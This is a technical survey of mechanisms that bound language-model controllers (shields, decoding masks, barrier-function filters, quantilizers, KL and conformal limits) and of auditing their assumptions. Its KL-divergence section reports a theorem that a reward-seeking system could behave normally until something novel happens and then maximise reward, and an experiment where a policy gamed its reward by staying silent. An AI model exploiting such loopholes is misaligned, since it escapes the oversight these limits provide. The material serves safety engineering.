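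In a simulated power-management task, a controller that ignored safety failed with a probability of 47.9%. A common kind of threshold shield blocked none of its actions, so the risk stayed at 47.9%, above the 1% limit. A shield built from logs reduced the risk to 1.0% and permitted 79% of the controller's choices, slightly more than the 77% permitted by a classical shield. The gain was larger in a slippery corridor with a 10% limit, where the log-based shield permitted 20% of choices and the classical one 2%. These shields must store parts of the history, but even the slowest answered about 700 queries a second.

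### When the probabilities are estimates

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, cover the case in which the engineer knows each probability only as a range. Their shield starts with a risk budget, such as 0.5. At each step, the controller proposes an action and also declares a budget v(s′) for every possible next state. The shield accepts the proposal if

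max Σ P(s′ | s, a) · v(s′) ≤ current budget,

where the maximum is over all probabilities in the ranges. No state may receive a budget below the lowest risk the controller can guarantee from there. If the controller chooses at random between proposals, their average has to meet the condition.

In the corridor example, a controller could declare a budget of 1 for the left corridor and 0 for the right. With a fair coin, the sum is exactly 0.5 and the shield accepts the budgets. If the chance of going left is known only to be between 40% and 60%, the worst case is 0.6 and the shield rejects them. Lowering the left budget to 0.8 reduces the worst case to 0.48, which is acceptable, and the controller may then take the fatal door there at most 80% of the time.

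Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that this shield is sound. Every controller that obeys it stays within the limit for all probabilities in the ranges and always has a permitted way to continue. They also prove that the shield is approximately optimal. For every safe controller, the shield permits one that earns nearly the same reward, or exactly the same if the software has computed the lowest guaranteed risks exactly. If the shield uses a simplified model of the plant, this second theorem also requires that the simplified history determine the full one.

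The theorems do not contradict the impossibility proof, because the controller now declares in advance how it will divide the risk between the corridors. A language model or other software would have to produce this declaration along with each action. A poor division could make the system less useful but not less safe.

The ranges are estimated from data and narrow slowly as trials accumulate. If an action has not caused a crash in 1,000 trials, the 95% confidence interval for its crash probability still extends to 0.37%. If the intervals for 1,000 transitions must all hold at once with 95% confidence, it extends to 1.05%. No number of trials can show that a crash is impossible, so an engineer who wants to set the probability to zero has to justify it some other way.

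In tests on simulated tasks including Pac-Man and media streaming, shields that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often missed the required level of safety when data were scarce. The robust shields met that level but earned less reward until they had more data, and with very few samples the ranges were too wide to build a shield. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, too few to measure a small risk, so the proof is stronger evidence than the tests.

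### SafeTap's shield for a walking robot

*SafeTap* (Rodríguez and Sánchez, 2026) applies shield synthesis to a simulated four-legged robot that takes orders in ordinary language. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 translates each order into a 17-bit command. Four bits show which feet are on the ground now, and four show which should be on the ground next. Two bits select the gait (walk, trot, pace or gallop), four set a speed from 0 to 15, and the remaining three control turning, crouching and jumping, with one bit for each. The sensor readings take another 20 bits, which describe the terrain, slope, nearest obstacle, wind, battery level and any recent disturbance. There are therefore 131,072 possible commands and about a million possible sensor readings.

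The safety rules are formulas about these fields. One of them is

always (terrain = slippery → speed ≤ 3).

On slippery ground, the speed bits 0101 (5) break this rule and 0011 (3) satisfy it. Other example rules forbid galloping on slopes above 8 and jumping when the battery is below 2, and require the robot to slow to 5 or less after exceeding 10. The engineer can also specify limits on the environment, for instance that the slope changes by at most 2 per step. These limits restrict the opponent in the game and can make the shield less strict.

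The tool ShieldBit solves the game before the robot starts. The resulting shield is a finite-state machine whose state records relevant history, such as whether the robot has been slipping for several steps. If a command would break a rule, a correction function computes a permitted one. Any permitted command satisfies the specification. For example, speeds of 0 and 3 both satisfy the slippery-ground rule. The choice of function therefore determines how closely the corrected command follows the user's intention.

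ShieldBit could also synthesise a complete controller, but Rodríguez and Sánchez decided against that. Bits cannot capture the shape of the ground or the forces on the feet well enough, so a complete controller would be too cautious, too crude or too large to compute.

Four virtual robots were tested in 120 runs each. A run lasted 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds, and the terrain had a 5% chance of changing at every step. Without the shield, the robots broke the rules 495 times when a person gave the orders, 560 times when Claude also planned the orders, and 356 times when another copy of Claude explained each problem to the planner. With the shield, there were no violations in any of the three settings.

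In another 160 runs, users gave odd orders such as "Show us how nervous you are". Claude always produced a valid bit string, but the robots broke the rules 123 times without the shield and never with it. In longer runs of 10,000 steps, explaining the corrections to the planner reduced its repeated unsafe proposals from an average of 42 to 17 per robot type.

The zeros are expected given the proof, because the tests appear to count violations of the rules the shield enforces. They confirm that the software works, but not that the rules keep a robot from falling. The number of "instability events" would be better evidence. The unshielded runs with unusual orders had 104, but the published results give no figure for the shielded runs.

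In the runs with odd orders, the shield changed 7% of commands, or about 11,300, although the unshielded robots broke the rules only 123 times. Either a single violation can last for many steps, or the shield blocked many commands that would have done no harm. The average speed also fell from 10.95 to 7.08. On a scale of 0 to 15, changing 7% of commands can lower the average by only about 1, so the shield must also have affected what the robots did between corrections.

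The shield took about 0.1 ms of the 20 ms available at each step. Claude's translation reportedly took 3.6 ms, far less than a hosted model of this kind normally needs, so the figure may be the time for one answer averaged over many steps. Rodríguez and Sánchez have not yet tested the shield on a physical robot, where sensor noise, rounding and contact forces could invalidate the model. One of their example rules, that the robot must eventually walk after a disturbance, is a liveness property, which 20-second runs cannot test.

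### Masks inside the language model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In constrained decoding, software sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero before each choice and rescales the rest. The resulting guarantee depends on how the software decides which tokens to forbid.

A grammar mask enforces form, such as correct brackets and known action names. It would accept "put plate in dishwasher" while the dishwasher is closed. Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, build the mask from the preconditions and effects of actions instead. Let s be the set of facts that currently hold. An action a is applicable if all its preconditions are in s, and carrying it out changes the state to

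s′ = (s without the facts that a removes) plus the facts that a adds.

The decoder permits a token only if the text so far plus that token could still become the name of an applicable action. Suppose a robot is holding a plate in front of a closed dishwasher, and the language model gives "put" a probability of 70%, "open" 20% and "walk" 10%. Putting the plate in requires an open dishwasher, so the decoder reduces "put" to zero, and the others rise to 67% and 33%. After the language model writes "open dishwasher", the software updates the state and "put" becomes available. Since every action is applicable in the state where it occurs, the whole plan is valid in the model of the world.

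*Meta-Ctrl* (Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 100 household tasks. Only 1% of the model's plans ran to the end, whether it had no mask or a mask that enforced syntax. When the mask also enforced preconditions and goals, 100% ran to the end, and 47% completed the whole task according to the benchmark.

A plan that runs may still achieve nothing. On the VirtualHome benchmark, a syntax mask raised the share of Llama 3 8B's plans that ran from 23.6% to 97.3%, but the share that achieved the goal fell from 21.3% to 1.4%. The mask had steered the model towards the shortest well-formed plans, which did almost nothing. To avoid this, Yidou-Weng and colleagues look ahead to the end of the plan and weight each token by

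(the model's probability for the token) × (the estimated chance that the finished plan satisfies the constraints).

A straightforward implementation tracks the text and the state of the household together, which would take 107 TB of memory for a typical task. Tracking the text token by token and the household action by action takes 1.6 GB. With this method, the same model achieved 90.4% of the VirtualHome goals. Albinhassan and colleagues instead combine the mask with a tree search over possible plans. On the harder of their two benchmarks, the mask alone solved 32.3% of tasks, the search alone 29.2%, and the two together 95.5%.

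Some of this success depends little on the language model. A plain search through Yidou-Weng and colleagues' constraints, with no language model, achieved 83.8% of the same VirtualHome goals. On one part of another benchmark, the search achieved 52%, while the full method achieved 36%. Builders of such systems should run this comparison, because a search program without a language model is easier to verify.

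The guarantee holds only if the preconditions are correct and the software starts from the right state, and a misread camera image can give it the wrong one. Yidou-Weng and colleagues tested 60 plans on a real robot arm. All 60 were valid, and the arm completed 51. The other nine failed because of perception or grasping errors.

If no plan satisfies the constraints, their software also drops the preconditions and enforces only syntax. This may not be rare, since the constraints wrongly rejected 17% of the reference plans on one benchmark. A safety-critical system should not copy this fallback, because it would be safer to stop or ask a person.

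An action can satisfy its preconditions and still be unsafe. For example, a robot can put a metal bowl in a microwave and switch it on without violating any of the usual preconditions. The engineer has to add a rule for each such hazard or also run a shield.

### Correcting continuous commands

A mask works for a menu of actions, but a throttle or steering angle can take any value in a range. A safety filter changes such a command as little as possible. Suppose the plant's state x changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the command, and let h(x) be a function that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. Du and Chan give the condition for h to be a control barrier function. In every safe state, some available command u must satisfy

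L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)·u ≥ −α(h(x)).

The left side is the rate at which h changes. L_f h is the part due to the plant's own motion and L_g h·u is the part due to the command. The function α increases with h and is zero at the edge. The system may therefore approach the edge, but ever more slowly, and may not cross it. The filter takes the proposed command u_p and solves

minimise ‖u − u_p‖² subject to this condition.

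For the car, h = d − v²/12 and the command is the acceleration a. The distance d shrinks at rate v, so h changes at the rate −v − va/6. With α(h) = kh, the condition becomes

a ≤ 6kh/v − 6.

At a speed of 20 m/s and a distance of 45 m, h is 11.7 m. If k is 2 per second, the acceleration limit is 1.0 m/s², so the filter reduces a proposed acceleration of 2 m/s² to 1.0 m/s² and allows a proposal to hold speed. If k is 1 per second, the limit is −2.5 m/s² and the car already has to brake. At the edge of the safe set, the limit is −6 m/s² for any k. The brakes can deliver that, so a permitted command always exists.

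When there are several commands at once, the filter can correct one and leave the others unchanged. Suppose a drone is 2 m from a wall, and the language model's output commands it to fly at 3 m/s towards the wall and 1 m/s along it. With h equal to the distance and k = 1, the drone may approach at no more than 2 m/s. The filter reduces the speed towards the wall to 2 m/s and leaves the speed along it at 1 m/s.

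The proof assumes the filter updates the command continuously. If the car held the permitted 1.0 m/s² for half a second, it would need 45.1 m and would leave the safe set by about 0.1 m. For a controller that acts every half second, the engineer has to use the calculation behind the action mask, which permits at most 0.92 m/s².

### Predictive and learned filters

Finding a suitable h is difficult for complicated plants, and a predictive filter does not need one. Like Black-Box Simplex, it simulates the proposed command followed by an attempt to recover, and accepts the command only if the whole simulation is safe.

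Pandya, Bland and colleagues, in *From Refusal to Recovery*, a study from the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, describe the ideal version. They define the value of a state as

V = max over all policies of (the smallest future margin to failure).

A positive value means that some policy keeps the system safe. The value of an action is calculated the same way, starting with that action. For the car at 20 m/s and 45 m, the value is −2.0 m for accelerating at 2 m/s², 1.7 m for holding speed, and 5.2 m for braking at 2 m/s². The filter executes any action with a positive value and otherwise switches to the policy with the best margin.

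For most tasks involving language models, nobody can calculate V exactly. Pandya and colleagues therefore trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, to estimate it by trial and error in simulators. The resulting filter, ReGuard, uses a text description of the situation to evaluate the proposed action and suggests a replacement if necessary.

One of their examples, a shopping agent, shows why a filter has to look ahead. The cart holds seven items worth $469.89, the budget is $50, and the agent can remove five items before checkout. An unfiltered Llama model first removed the items priced at $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47. Failure was then certain even before checkout, because with two removals left, the cheapest two items it could keep were priced at $34.00 and $16.99, which is 99 cents over budget. The agent checked out at $118.98. ReGuard stayed within budget for seven of eight starting carts,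 as did GPT-4o without special training, while the unfiltered Llama models did so for four or five.

In a driving simulation, the models steered a car past obstacles based on a text description. ReGuard's recovery policy reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A version with direct access to the car's true position failed in 13.2%. GPT-5 on its lowest thinking setting failed in 59.4% and GPT-4o in 68.2%, but both models are old, so the comparison is weak evidence about current ones.

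ReGuard's main weakness is that it often classifies unsafe actions as safe. It flagged only 56% of the actions from which its own recovery policy could not save the car. Its failure rate of 18.8% is also far too high for a guarantee, and the training provides no proof. An engineer could still place such a filter in front of a verified shield, where it could reduce the number of dangerous proposals that reach the shield. The proof would then depend only on the shield.

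The study also found that the monitor and the recovery policy have to match. A monitor trained only to predict whether the next step would cause a collision raised the alarm so late that the car often could no longer avoid one, so even a good recovery policy barely helped.

In a final experiment, ReGuard could only advise a simulated human driver. A separate program supplied the correct manoeuvre, and ReGuard had to persuade the driver to make it. The failure rate fell from 54.7% to 25.4% with an ordinary driver, but only from 67.8% to 57.1% with one who listened only to advice that sounded urgent. A filter that only advises does not bound what the plant does, because the driver can ignore it.

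## Choosing how wide the limit should be

Clamps, fallbacks and shields all enforce a limit, but an engineer still has to choose how wide to make it. If the language model sets a parameter with a known effect on the command, the engineer can base the width on the stability margin of the control loop. If the model chooses among actions that a trusted controller might also have taken, and that controller's accident rate is known, the engineer can use a probability budget. If the system repeats a decision many times and mistakes do no lasting harm, the engineer can use logged data.

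### From a stability margin

Input-to-state stability came up earlier with a car's speed error. Its formal definition concerns a deviation x and a disturbance d. The loop is input-to-state stable if

|x(t)| ≤ f(|x(0)|, t) + g(largest |d| so far),

where f shrinks to zero over time and g is zero when there is no disturbance and grows with it. The effect of a bad start fades, and the deviation that remains is at most g.

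To apply this to a language model, Du and Chan split the parameter it sets into an ideal value and an error δ. If changing the parameter by one unit changes the command by at most L, then

error in the command ≤ L · |δ|.

The loop reacts to this error as it would to a gust of wind. Suppose a robot's distance x from its path, in metres, changes at the rate

x′ = −2x + 1.5δ.

The controller corrects the deviation at a rate of 2 per second, and L is 1.5. Solving the equation gives

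|x(t)| ≤ e^(−2t) · |x(0)| + 0.75 · (largest |δ|).

To keep the robot within 0.5 m of the path in the long run, δ can be at most 0.5/0.75, or about 0.67. The limit cannot be any wider, because a constant error of 0.67 holds the robot exactly 0.5 m from the path. A robot that starts within 0.5 m of the path stays within that distance, but one that starts 2 m away may still be 0.7 m away after a second.

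In general, the largest safe error is the permitted deviation times the correction rate, divided by L. The engineer should use the lowest plausible correction rate and the highest plausible L. If tests show only that the correction rate is between 1.5 and 2.5 and L is between 1.2 and 1.8, the limit is 0.5 × 1.5/1.8, or 0.42. Other disturbances also lower the limit, because the same correction has to offset them. If wind can add 0.4 m/s to x′ in the original example, the limit falls from 0.67 to 0.4.

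To turn this number into a clamp, you need to know something about the ideal value. If the ideal value is always 10, the clamp can run from 9.33 to 10.67. If it can be anywhere from 9.8 to 10.2, the clamp has to be narrower, from 9.53 to 10.47, because the model might choose a value at one end of the clamp when the ideal value is at the opposite end of its own range.

Delay also uses up the margin. Suppose software limits each answer to a band around a baseline calculated when it sent the request. The model takes 5 seconds to answer, and the answer stays in force for another 5, so the baseline is 10 seconds old by the end. If the ideal value drifts by 0.05 a second, the drift adds 0.5 to the error and leaves only 0.17 for the model's mistakes. Recalculating the baseline and reapplying the clamp at every control step avoids this loss.

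Du and Chan assume only that the model's error has at most a given chance of exceeding a given size. This bound is much weaker than a clamp. Suppose that in tests the error exceeds 0.67 in one call out of 1,000. A system that calls the model every 5 seconds makes 720 calls an hour, so the chance of at least one larger error in an hour is about 51%. The bound also doesn't limit how large that error is. An error of 10 that lasts a few seconds would push the robot about 7.5 m off its path.

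The one-in-1,000 figure also does not apply under attack, because an attacker can use a prompt that produces a large error on every call. A clamp at 0.67 still works, because its guarantee does not depend on how often the model is wrong.

### From a probability budget

When the language model picks actions, there may be no useful distance between a good choice and a bad one. The engineer can instead limit how much more likely each action becomes. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Let p₀ be a trusted policy with an acceptable accident rate, and let p be the policy that results once the language model has some influence. The limit is

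p(a | s) ≤ β · p₀(a | s) for every action a and state s.

The probability of a particular run is the product of the probabilities of its actions and of the plant's responses. The responses have the same probabilities under both policies, so a run of T steps is at most βᵀ times as likely as before. Adding up all the runs that contain a bad event gives

chance of the bad event under p ≤ βᵀ · (chance under p₀).

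With β = 1.05 and T = 100, the factor is about 131, so the chance of an accident could rise from one in 100,000 to one in 760. Over 200 steps, the factor is about 17,300. To keep the factor below 10 over 100 steps, β has to be at most 1.023. A loop that runs 20 times a second completes 100 steps in 5 seconds, so this kind of limit suits a few high-level decisions much better than a fast control loop.

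The factor is a worst case, which requires all 100 steps to contribute. Suppose the trusted policy nudges a vehicle left or right with equal probability at each step, and 60 or more left nudges out of 100 would put it in the wrong lane. Under the trusted policy, the chance of ending up in the wrong lane is 2.8%. If the language model raises the chance of each left nudge to 52.5%, that chance roughly triples, to about 8%. An engineer with a model of the plant can calculate the actual worst case, as Baheri and Wei do for software agents, and can often allow a larger β as a result.

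Software can enforce the limit with a simple procedure that doesn't need the language model's probabilities. In 95% of the steps, it draws an action from the trusted policy and carries it out. In the other 5%, chosen at random, it draws two actions from that policy and lets the language model pick one. In those steps an action can be at most twice as likely as under the trusted policy, so overall it is at most 0.95 + 0.05 × 2 = 1.05 times as likely. This holds even if the language model is hostile. The procedure also shows that a β of 1.05 leaves the language model little influence.

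### Quantilizers

A quantilizer applies this idea to a single choice. It ranks the trusted policy's possible actions by a score and picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it as a safer alternative to always choosing the highest-scoring action. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates the central property that no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the trusted policy, so a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has β = 10. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises Taylor's two main results, that the expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the trusted policy and that no other strategy with the same bound on cost does better. The bound holds for any ranking, so a language model could supply the scores.

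The bound weakens quickly when choices repeat. Three choices with q = 0.1 can make a bad sequence 1,000 times as likely. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions, assuming that costs are independent, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm.

Carey shows that the guarantee also depends on how the engineer counts harm. The engineer has to multiply the expected harm by 1/q without first subtracting any benefits. Suppose 99% of the trusted policy's actions bring a benefit of 10 and 1% cause a loss of 1,000, and the score leaves out both. The policy then loses 0.1 on average. If all the harmful actions are in the top tenth by score, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks them 10% of the time and loses 91 on average, whereas multiplying the policy's average loss by ten would give a limit of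 only 1.

In Carey's experiments, quantilizers learned from human play in three simulated tasks where the score was a poor guide to what the designer wanted. The quantilizers beat an ordinary optimiser in all three tasks, but only one, with q = 0.01 in a hopping task, did substantially better than plain imitation of the human players. In the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. One of these was a pinball game, the only task to which the guarantee applied. The top 1% of Carey's 380 recorded pinball games is about four games, which is very little to learn from.

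### Limits on KL divergence

Developers who train language models by trial and error usually limit the average change in probability instead of the largest one. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p‖p₀) = Σ p(a) · ln(p(a)/p₀(a)),

which is measured in nats. If no action is more than β times as likely, the divergence is at most ln β per step, so 100 steps with β = 1.05 use at most 4.9 nats. The reverse does not hold. If the trusted policy takes a harmful action once in a million choices, a policy that takes it 10% of the time has a divergence of only 1.06 nats, although the action is 100,000 times as likely.

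An engineer can set the limit by working backwards from an acceptable risk. To keep the probability of a one-in-a-million event below 1%, the divergence over the whole run has to stay below about 0.08 nats. A total divergence of 10 nats is enough to make a one-in-22,000 event certain.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, raise a more fundamental objection. The base policy is usually a learned imitation of trusted people, and a policy's divergence from the imitation can be small while its divergence from the people is infinite. For example, the people might never press a certain button, while the imitator presses it 1% of the time because it has seen too little data to rule that out. A policy identical to the imitator then has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes presses a button they never press.

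Their main theorem shows how a system that seeks reward could exploit this. An ideal imitator gives some weight to every simple hypothesis that fits its data, including "these people behave normally until something new happens, and then maximise the reward". When something new happens, the system can act as this hypothesis predicts. If the imitator gives the hypothesis a weight of one in 1,000, the switch uses at most 6.9 nats of the limit, however long the system then continues. More training data helps little, because simple events that have never happened before remain possible.

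Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an open language model. They trained a policy to write a teacher's lines in a conversation and rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. Mixtral wrote the student's lines and was also the base policy. With a total budget of 20 nats per conversation, the trained teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and received half the maximum reward. The first few silences used much of the budget, and later ones used almost none. A budget of 10 nats produced a milder version of this behaviour. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the unmodified model's teaching in 88.7% of comparisons with the 20-nat policy and 84.7% with the 10-nat policy.

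Lengthening the conversation without changing the total budget lowered the divergence per token, but the share of empty replies stayed about the same or rose. Engineers should therefore set the budget for the whole run. The experiment supports the claim that a small budget can produce a lasting change to simple behaviour. It does not show that the best-scoring policies are usually simple, which the theorem also depends on. The theorem also concerns an idealised imitator that no computer can run.

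Replacing KL divergence with total variation distance, which measures how much probability has moved between actions, makes matters worse because a limit of 1% would let a policy move 1% of the probability to an action that the trusted policy never takes. A finite KL divergence rules that out. Capping the ratio at each step also stops the system from using its whole budget in one step. If the base policy has a 0.1% chance of starting a silence, a cap of β = 1.05 lets the system raise that chance to at most 0.105%.

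The best protection is to measure the change against a trusted policy whose probabilities are known exactly, such as an existing controller. If only an imitation of trusted people is available, Cohen and colleagues propose using a pessimistic one. It considers every plausible model of those people and gives each action the lowest probability that any model gives it. If three models put an action at 20%, 5% and 0%, the action gets 0%. The probabilities then usually add up to less than 100%, and the system asks a person for help with a probability equal to the shortfall. With high probability, staying close to this imitator is at least as strict as staying close to the people. But nobody yet has a practical way to build one for a large language model.

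### From data

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, let the engineer choose an acceptable rate of violations and calculate β from logs. The method needs a safe policy p₀, an optimised policy p₁ that may be unsafe, and a record of which past actions broke a constraint. It has five steps:

1. Choose a tolerance α, such as 5% of actions.
2. For each candidate β, define a limited policy in which the probability of action a is proportional to the smaller of p₁(a) and β · p₀(a). A very small β gives the safe policy and a very large one gives the optimised policy.
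3. Estimate the violation rate of the limited policy from the logs. Each record gets a weight equal to the action's probability under the limited policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced the record. The software also adds one imaginary record with the worst possible outcome and the largest possible weight.
4. Start with the smallest β and increase it until the estimate exceeds α. Keep the last value that passed.
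5. In operation, draw an action from the safe policy and accept it with probability p₁(a)/(β · p₀(a)), or with certainty if that is above 1. Repeat until an action is accepted.

Suppose the safe policy chooses actions A, B and C with probabilities 70%, 25% and 5%, and the optimised policy chooses them with probabilities 20%, 30% and 50%. In 1,000 records from the safe policy, A never broke the constraint, B broke it in 5 of 250 cases, and C in 10 of 50.

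| β | A | B | C | Estimated violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 70% | 25% | 5% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 40% | 50% | 10% | 3.2% |
| 2 | 33% | 50% | 17% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 31% | 46% | 23% | 6.0% |
| 10 | 20% | 30% | 50% | 11.5% |

With a tolerance of 5%, the software chooses β = 2. It tries values in increasing order and stops at the first one that fails, because testing them all and picking the largest that looks safe would favour values whose estimates were too low by luck.

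The theorem states that the expected loss is at most

α + max(α, B − α) · ε,

where B is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much the chosen β changes, in relative terms, when one record is replaced. If α is 5%, B is 1 and ε is 0.02, the guaranteed rate is 6.9%, so the tolerance is not quite the guarantee. The theorem also assumes exact weights, which are too slow to compute when the logs come from several earlier policies. The published software approximates them.

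Four other assumptions matter for a language model. The safe policy must itself meet the tolerance. Software must be able to calculate the probability of each action under both policies, which many commercial language models do not allow. Each policy must give some probability to every action that the other can take. Finally, future situations must resemble those in the logs. Even then, the guarantee covers only the average, so a system that breaks the constraint half the time in a tenth of situations, and never in the rest, meets a 5% tolerance.

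An attacker can break the assumption about future situations, and the β from this method is then not a hard cap. In the table, β = 2 more than triples the probability of C, from 5% to 17%, because the software rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%. If a malicious prompt makes the optimised policy choose C 98% of the time and A and B 1% each, the limited policy with β = 2 chooses C 83% of the time. An engineer who needs a hard cap could give the unused probability to the safe policy instead of rescaling. C would then have a probability of 14%, and no action could be more than β + 1 times as likely as under the safe policy. The engineer would have to repeat the calibration for the changed rule.

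Prinster and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of task. In the first, software chose which data points to learn from, and the method kept violations at the 20% target. In the second, a small language model proposed strings of symbols that stood in for biological molecules. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the rules, but the method let the user set the rate. The third was a two-dimensional search problem, where violations stayed well below the 40% target. They also tested a related method that removes doubtful claims from medical answers, and it kept the share of false claims at or below each target.

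Those targets are far too high for a vehicle, and none of the tests involved a physical plant. Small tolerances need a lot of data, because the imaginary record alone can exceed them. For a tolerance of 0.1% and the largest weight in the β = 2 row, 3.3, the engineer needs about 3,300 records with no violations. The method therefore suits recommendations or laboratory designs, where the system can make mistakes and continue. For braking, a hard limit derived from a model of the car is more appropriate.

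### Measuring what the limit costs

To measure how much a limit reduces performance, the engineer can run the same scenarios with the trusted controller alone, with the language model under the limit, and, in simulation only, with the language model unrestricted. If a delivery takes 100 seconds with the trusted controller, 84 with the limited model and 80 with the unrestricted one, the limited model achieves 80% of the possible time savings. If the limited model is no faster than the trusted controller, it is better to use the trusted controller alone.

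The intervention rate, the share of proposals that the mechanism changes or rejects, is easier to measure because it does not require an unrestricted run, but it can be a poor guide to lost performance. The shield in SafeTap, the walking-robot system, changed 7% of commands, while average speed fell by 35%. Recording the size of each correction also helps, as does replaying rejected proposals in simulation to see how many would have caused a violation. If hardly any would have, the limit may be too tight or the model of the plant too conservative.

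For shields that allow some risk, the width also depends on what the engineer assumes about situations that the current run did not reach. Heck and colleagues define two extremes, an optimistic shield built on the assumption that the system would have acted as safely as possible in those situations, and a pessimistic shield built on the assumption that it would have acted as unsafely as possible. In the earlier example of the robot and the two corridors, an optimistic shield would permit both fatal doors, so the robot could die every time, and a pessimistic one would permit neither. In their experiments, optimistic shields blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions, and pessimistic ones permitted the same actions as classical shields that allow no avoidable risk.

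A tighter limit can improve performance. When Prinster and colleagues' language model designed strings of symbols, a tolerance somewhat above 60% gave slightly better results than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts on invalid strings. In some of the data-selection tests, the limited policy also ended with a lower prediction error than the unrestricted one. Several widths are therefore worth testing, since the widest safe limit may not be the most useful.

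### A risk needs a time horizon

A limit such as "at most 1% risk" is definite only once the engineer states the period it covers. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) defines its risk threshold, θ, over the next h steps. Its shield permits an action if the system could still get through those steps safely with a probability of at least 1 − θ.

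If a loop runs 20 times a second and h is 100, the threshold covers 5 seconds. A 1% risk of failure in each 5-second period gives a 99.9% chance of at least one failure in an hour. To keep the risk for the hour at 1%, the risk per period has to be about one in 72,000. The engineer should start from the acceptable risk for a whole trip or a year of operation and divide it among the periods.

The horizon must also be long enough to cover a full stop or a return to an invariant set, because a car can lose the ability to stop in time well before it hits anything. A long horizon alone does not limit the total risk, because Brorholt and colleagues' shield, like the threshold shields described earlier, does not count risks the system has already taken.

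### When to widen the limit

Better knowledge of the plant is a good reason to widen a limit. For the robot following a path, the uncertain measurements gave a limit of 0.42. If further tests narrow the correction rate to 1.8–2.2 and L to 1.4–1.6, the limit rises to 0.56 with no loss of safety.

Brorholt and colleagues automate this for shields. Their software is given each action's possible outcomes but not their probabilities. It counts outcomes during operation, calculates a range for each probability and recomputes the shield as the ranges narrow. Suppose the tolerance is 20% and the estimated risk of an action is between 10% and 30%. A robust shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses the lower figure and allows it. If more data narrow the range to between 12% and 18%, the robust shield allows the action too.

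A robust shield, however, may never get those data. If it always blocks an action, the system never tries it, and the range stays wide. An optimistic shield collects the data by allowing the action despite the risk. For a physical plant, it is usually better to collect them another way, such as on a test track, at low speed or with a person ready to take over.

A year without accidents under a narrow limit is weaker evidence for widening it than it seems, because the limit itself may have prevented accidents. If the language model rarely reached the edge of its range, the record is also little evidence of what would happen beyond it. The engineer should check the wider limit with the same proof or calibration used for the old one, and the language model should have no say in the decision.

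A language model's track record is the least reliable reason to widen a limit. A model that has made 10,000 good proposals can still make a bad one after an update or when an attacker finds the right prompt. A better measurement of the brakes is a more reliable reason, because it remains valid whatever the model proposes, as long as the brakes do not change.

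## Checking that the guarantee holds in the assembled system

A proof that a car always stops in time is about a mathematical car. The real one has worn brake pads, a dirty camera and a computer that sometimes stalls, and the guarantee applies to it only while every assumption of the proof remains true. Auditing the assumptions is therefore a separate job from checking the proof. For each assumption, the engineer should:

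1. write it as an inequality that someone can measure;
2. log that quantity while the system runs;
3. break the assumption deliberately in a test;
4. decide in advance what the system does when it fails.

Zheng and colleagues recommend recording assumptions in contracts between components. A camera system's contract, for instance, would state the lighting, delay and sensor quality the system needs, and what its output guarantees under those conditions.

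### Six assumptions to audit

The plant model fails when load, wear or weather changes how the plant responds. The failure shows up as a gap between the predicted and measured next state. If full braking for 0.1 s should cut a car's speed by 0.6 m/s but cuts it by only 0.45 m/s, the brakes are delivering 4.5 m/s², and stopping from 20 m/s takes 44.4 m instead of 33.3 m. The monitor should start using the lower deceleration immediately. Ordinary driving may never reveal the problem, because a car that always brakes gently at 2 m/s² can match the model perfectly even if its brakes can no longer deliver 6 m/s². Someone therefore has to test hard braking on purpose.

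Sensor readings can be noisy, biased or missing. Noise is the easiest to handle, because the engineer can build it into the safety condition. If the measured distance may be wrong by up to 1 m and the speed by up to 0.5 m/s, a car that measures its speed as 20 m/s needs a distance reading of at least 1 + 20.5²/12 = 36.0 m instead of 33.3 m. A controller trained to be safe still needs such a margin. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* that bounded errors in sensor readings alone can make safety-trained controllers violate their constraints. A margin for noise does not help when the sensor misses an obstacle entirely. Comparing two different kinds of sensor, such as a camera and a radar, can reveal an obstacle that one of them misses, and the car should brake if either detects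 something.

Timing proofs depend on the longest delay, but logs often report averages. The switch distances calculated earlier for a Simplex monitor are valid only if every check runs on time. Timestamps on every reading and command reveal late checks and stale data. If a vehicle is approaching a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s, a distance reading that is half a second old is 10 m too long. A watchdog, a separate timer that triggers the fallback when the monitor misses a deadline, limits the harm from late checks. The slowest run in testing may not be the slowest possible, so the engineer also needs to analyze the code and processor load.

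Actuators can respond late, weakly or not at all. A delay of 0.3 s before the brakes take hold adds 6 m to the stopping distance from 20 m/s. Comparing each command with the measured response shows the fault. The fallback often uses the same brakes as the main controller, so one failure can disable both. A second way to brake solves this. After a partial fault, the car can continue at a lower speed.

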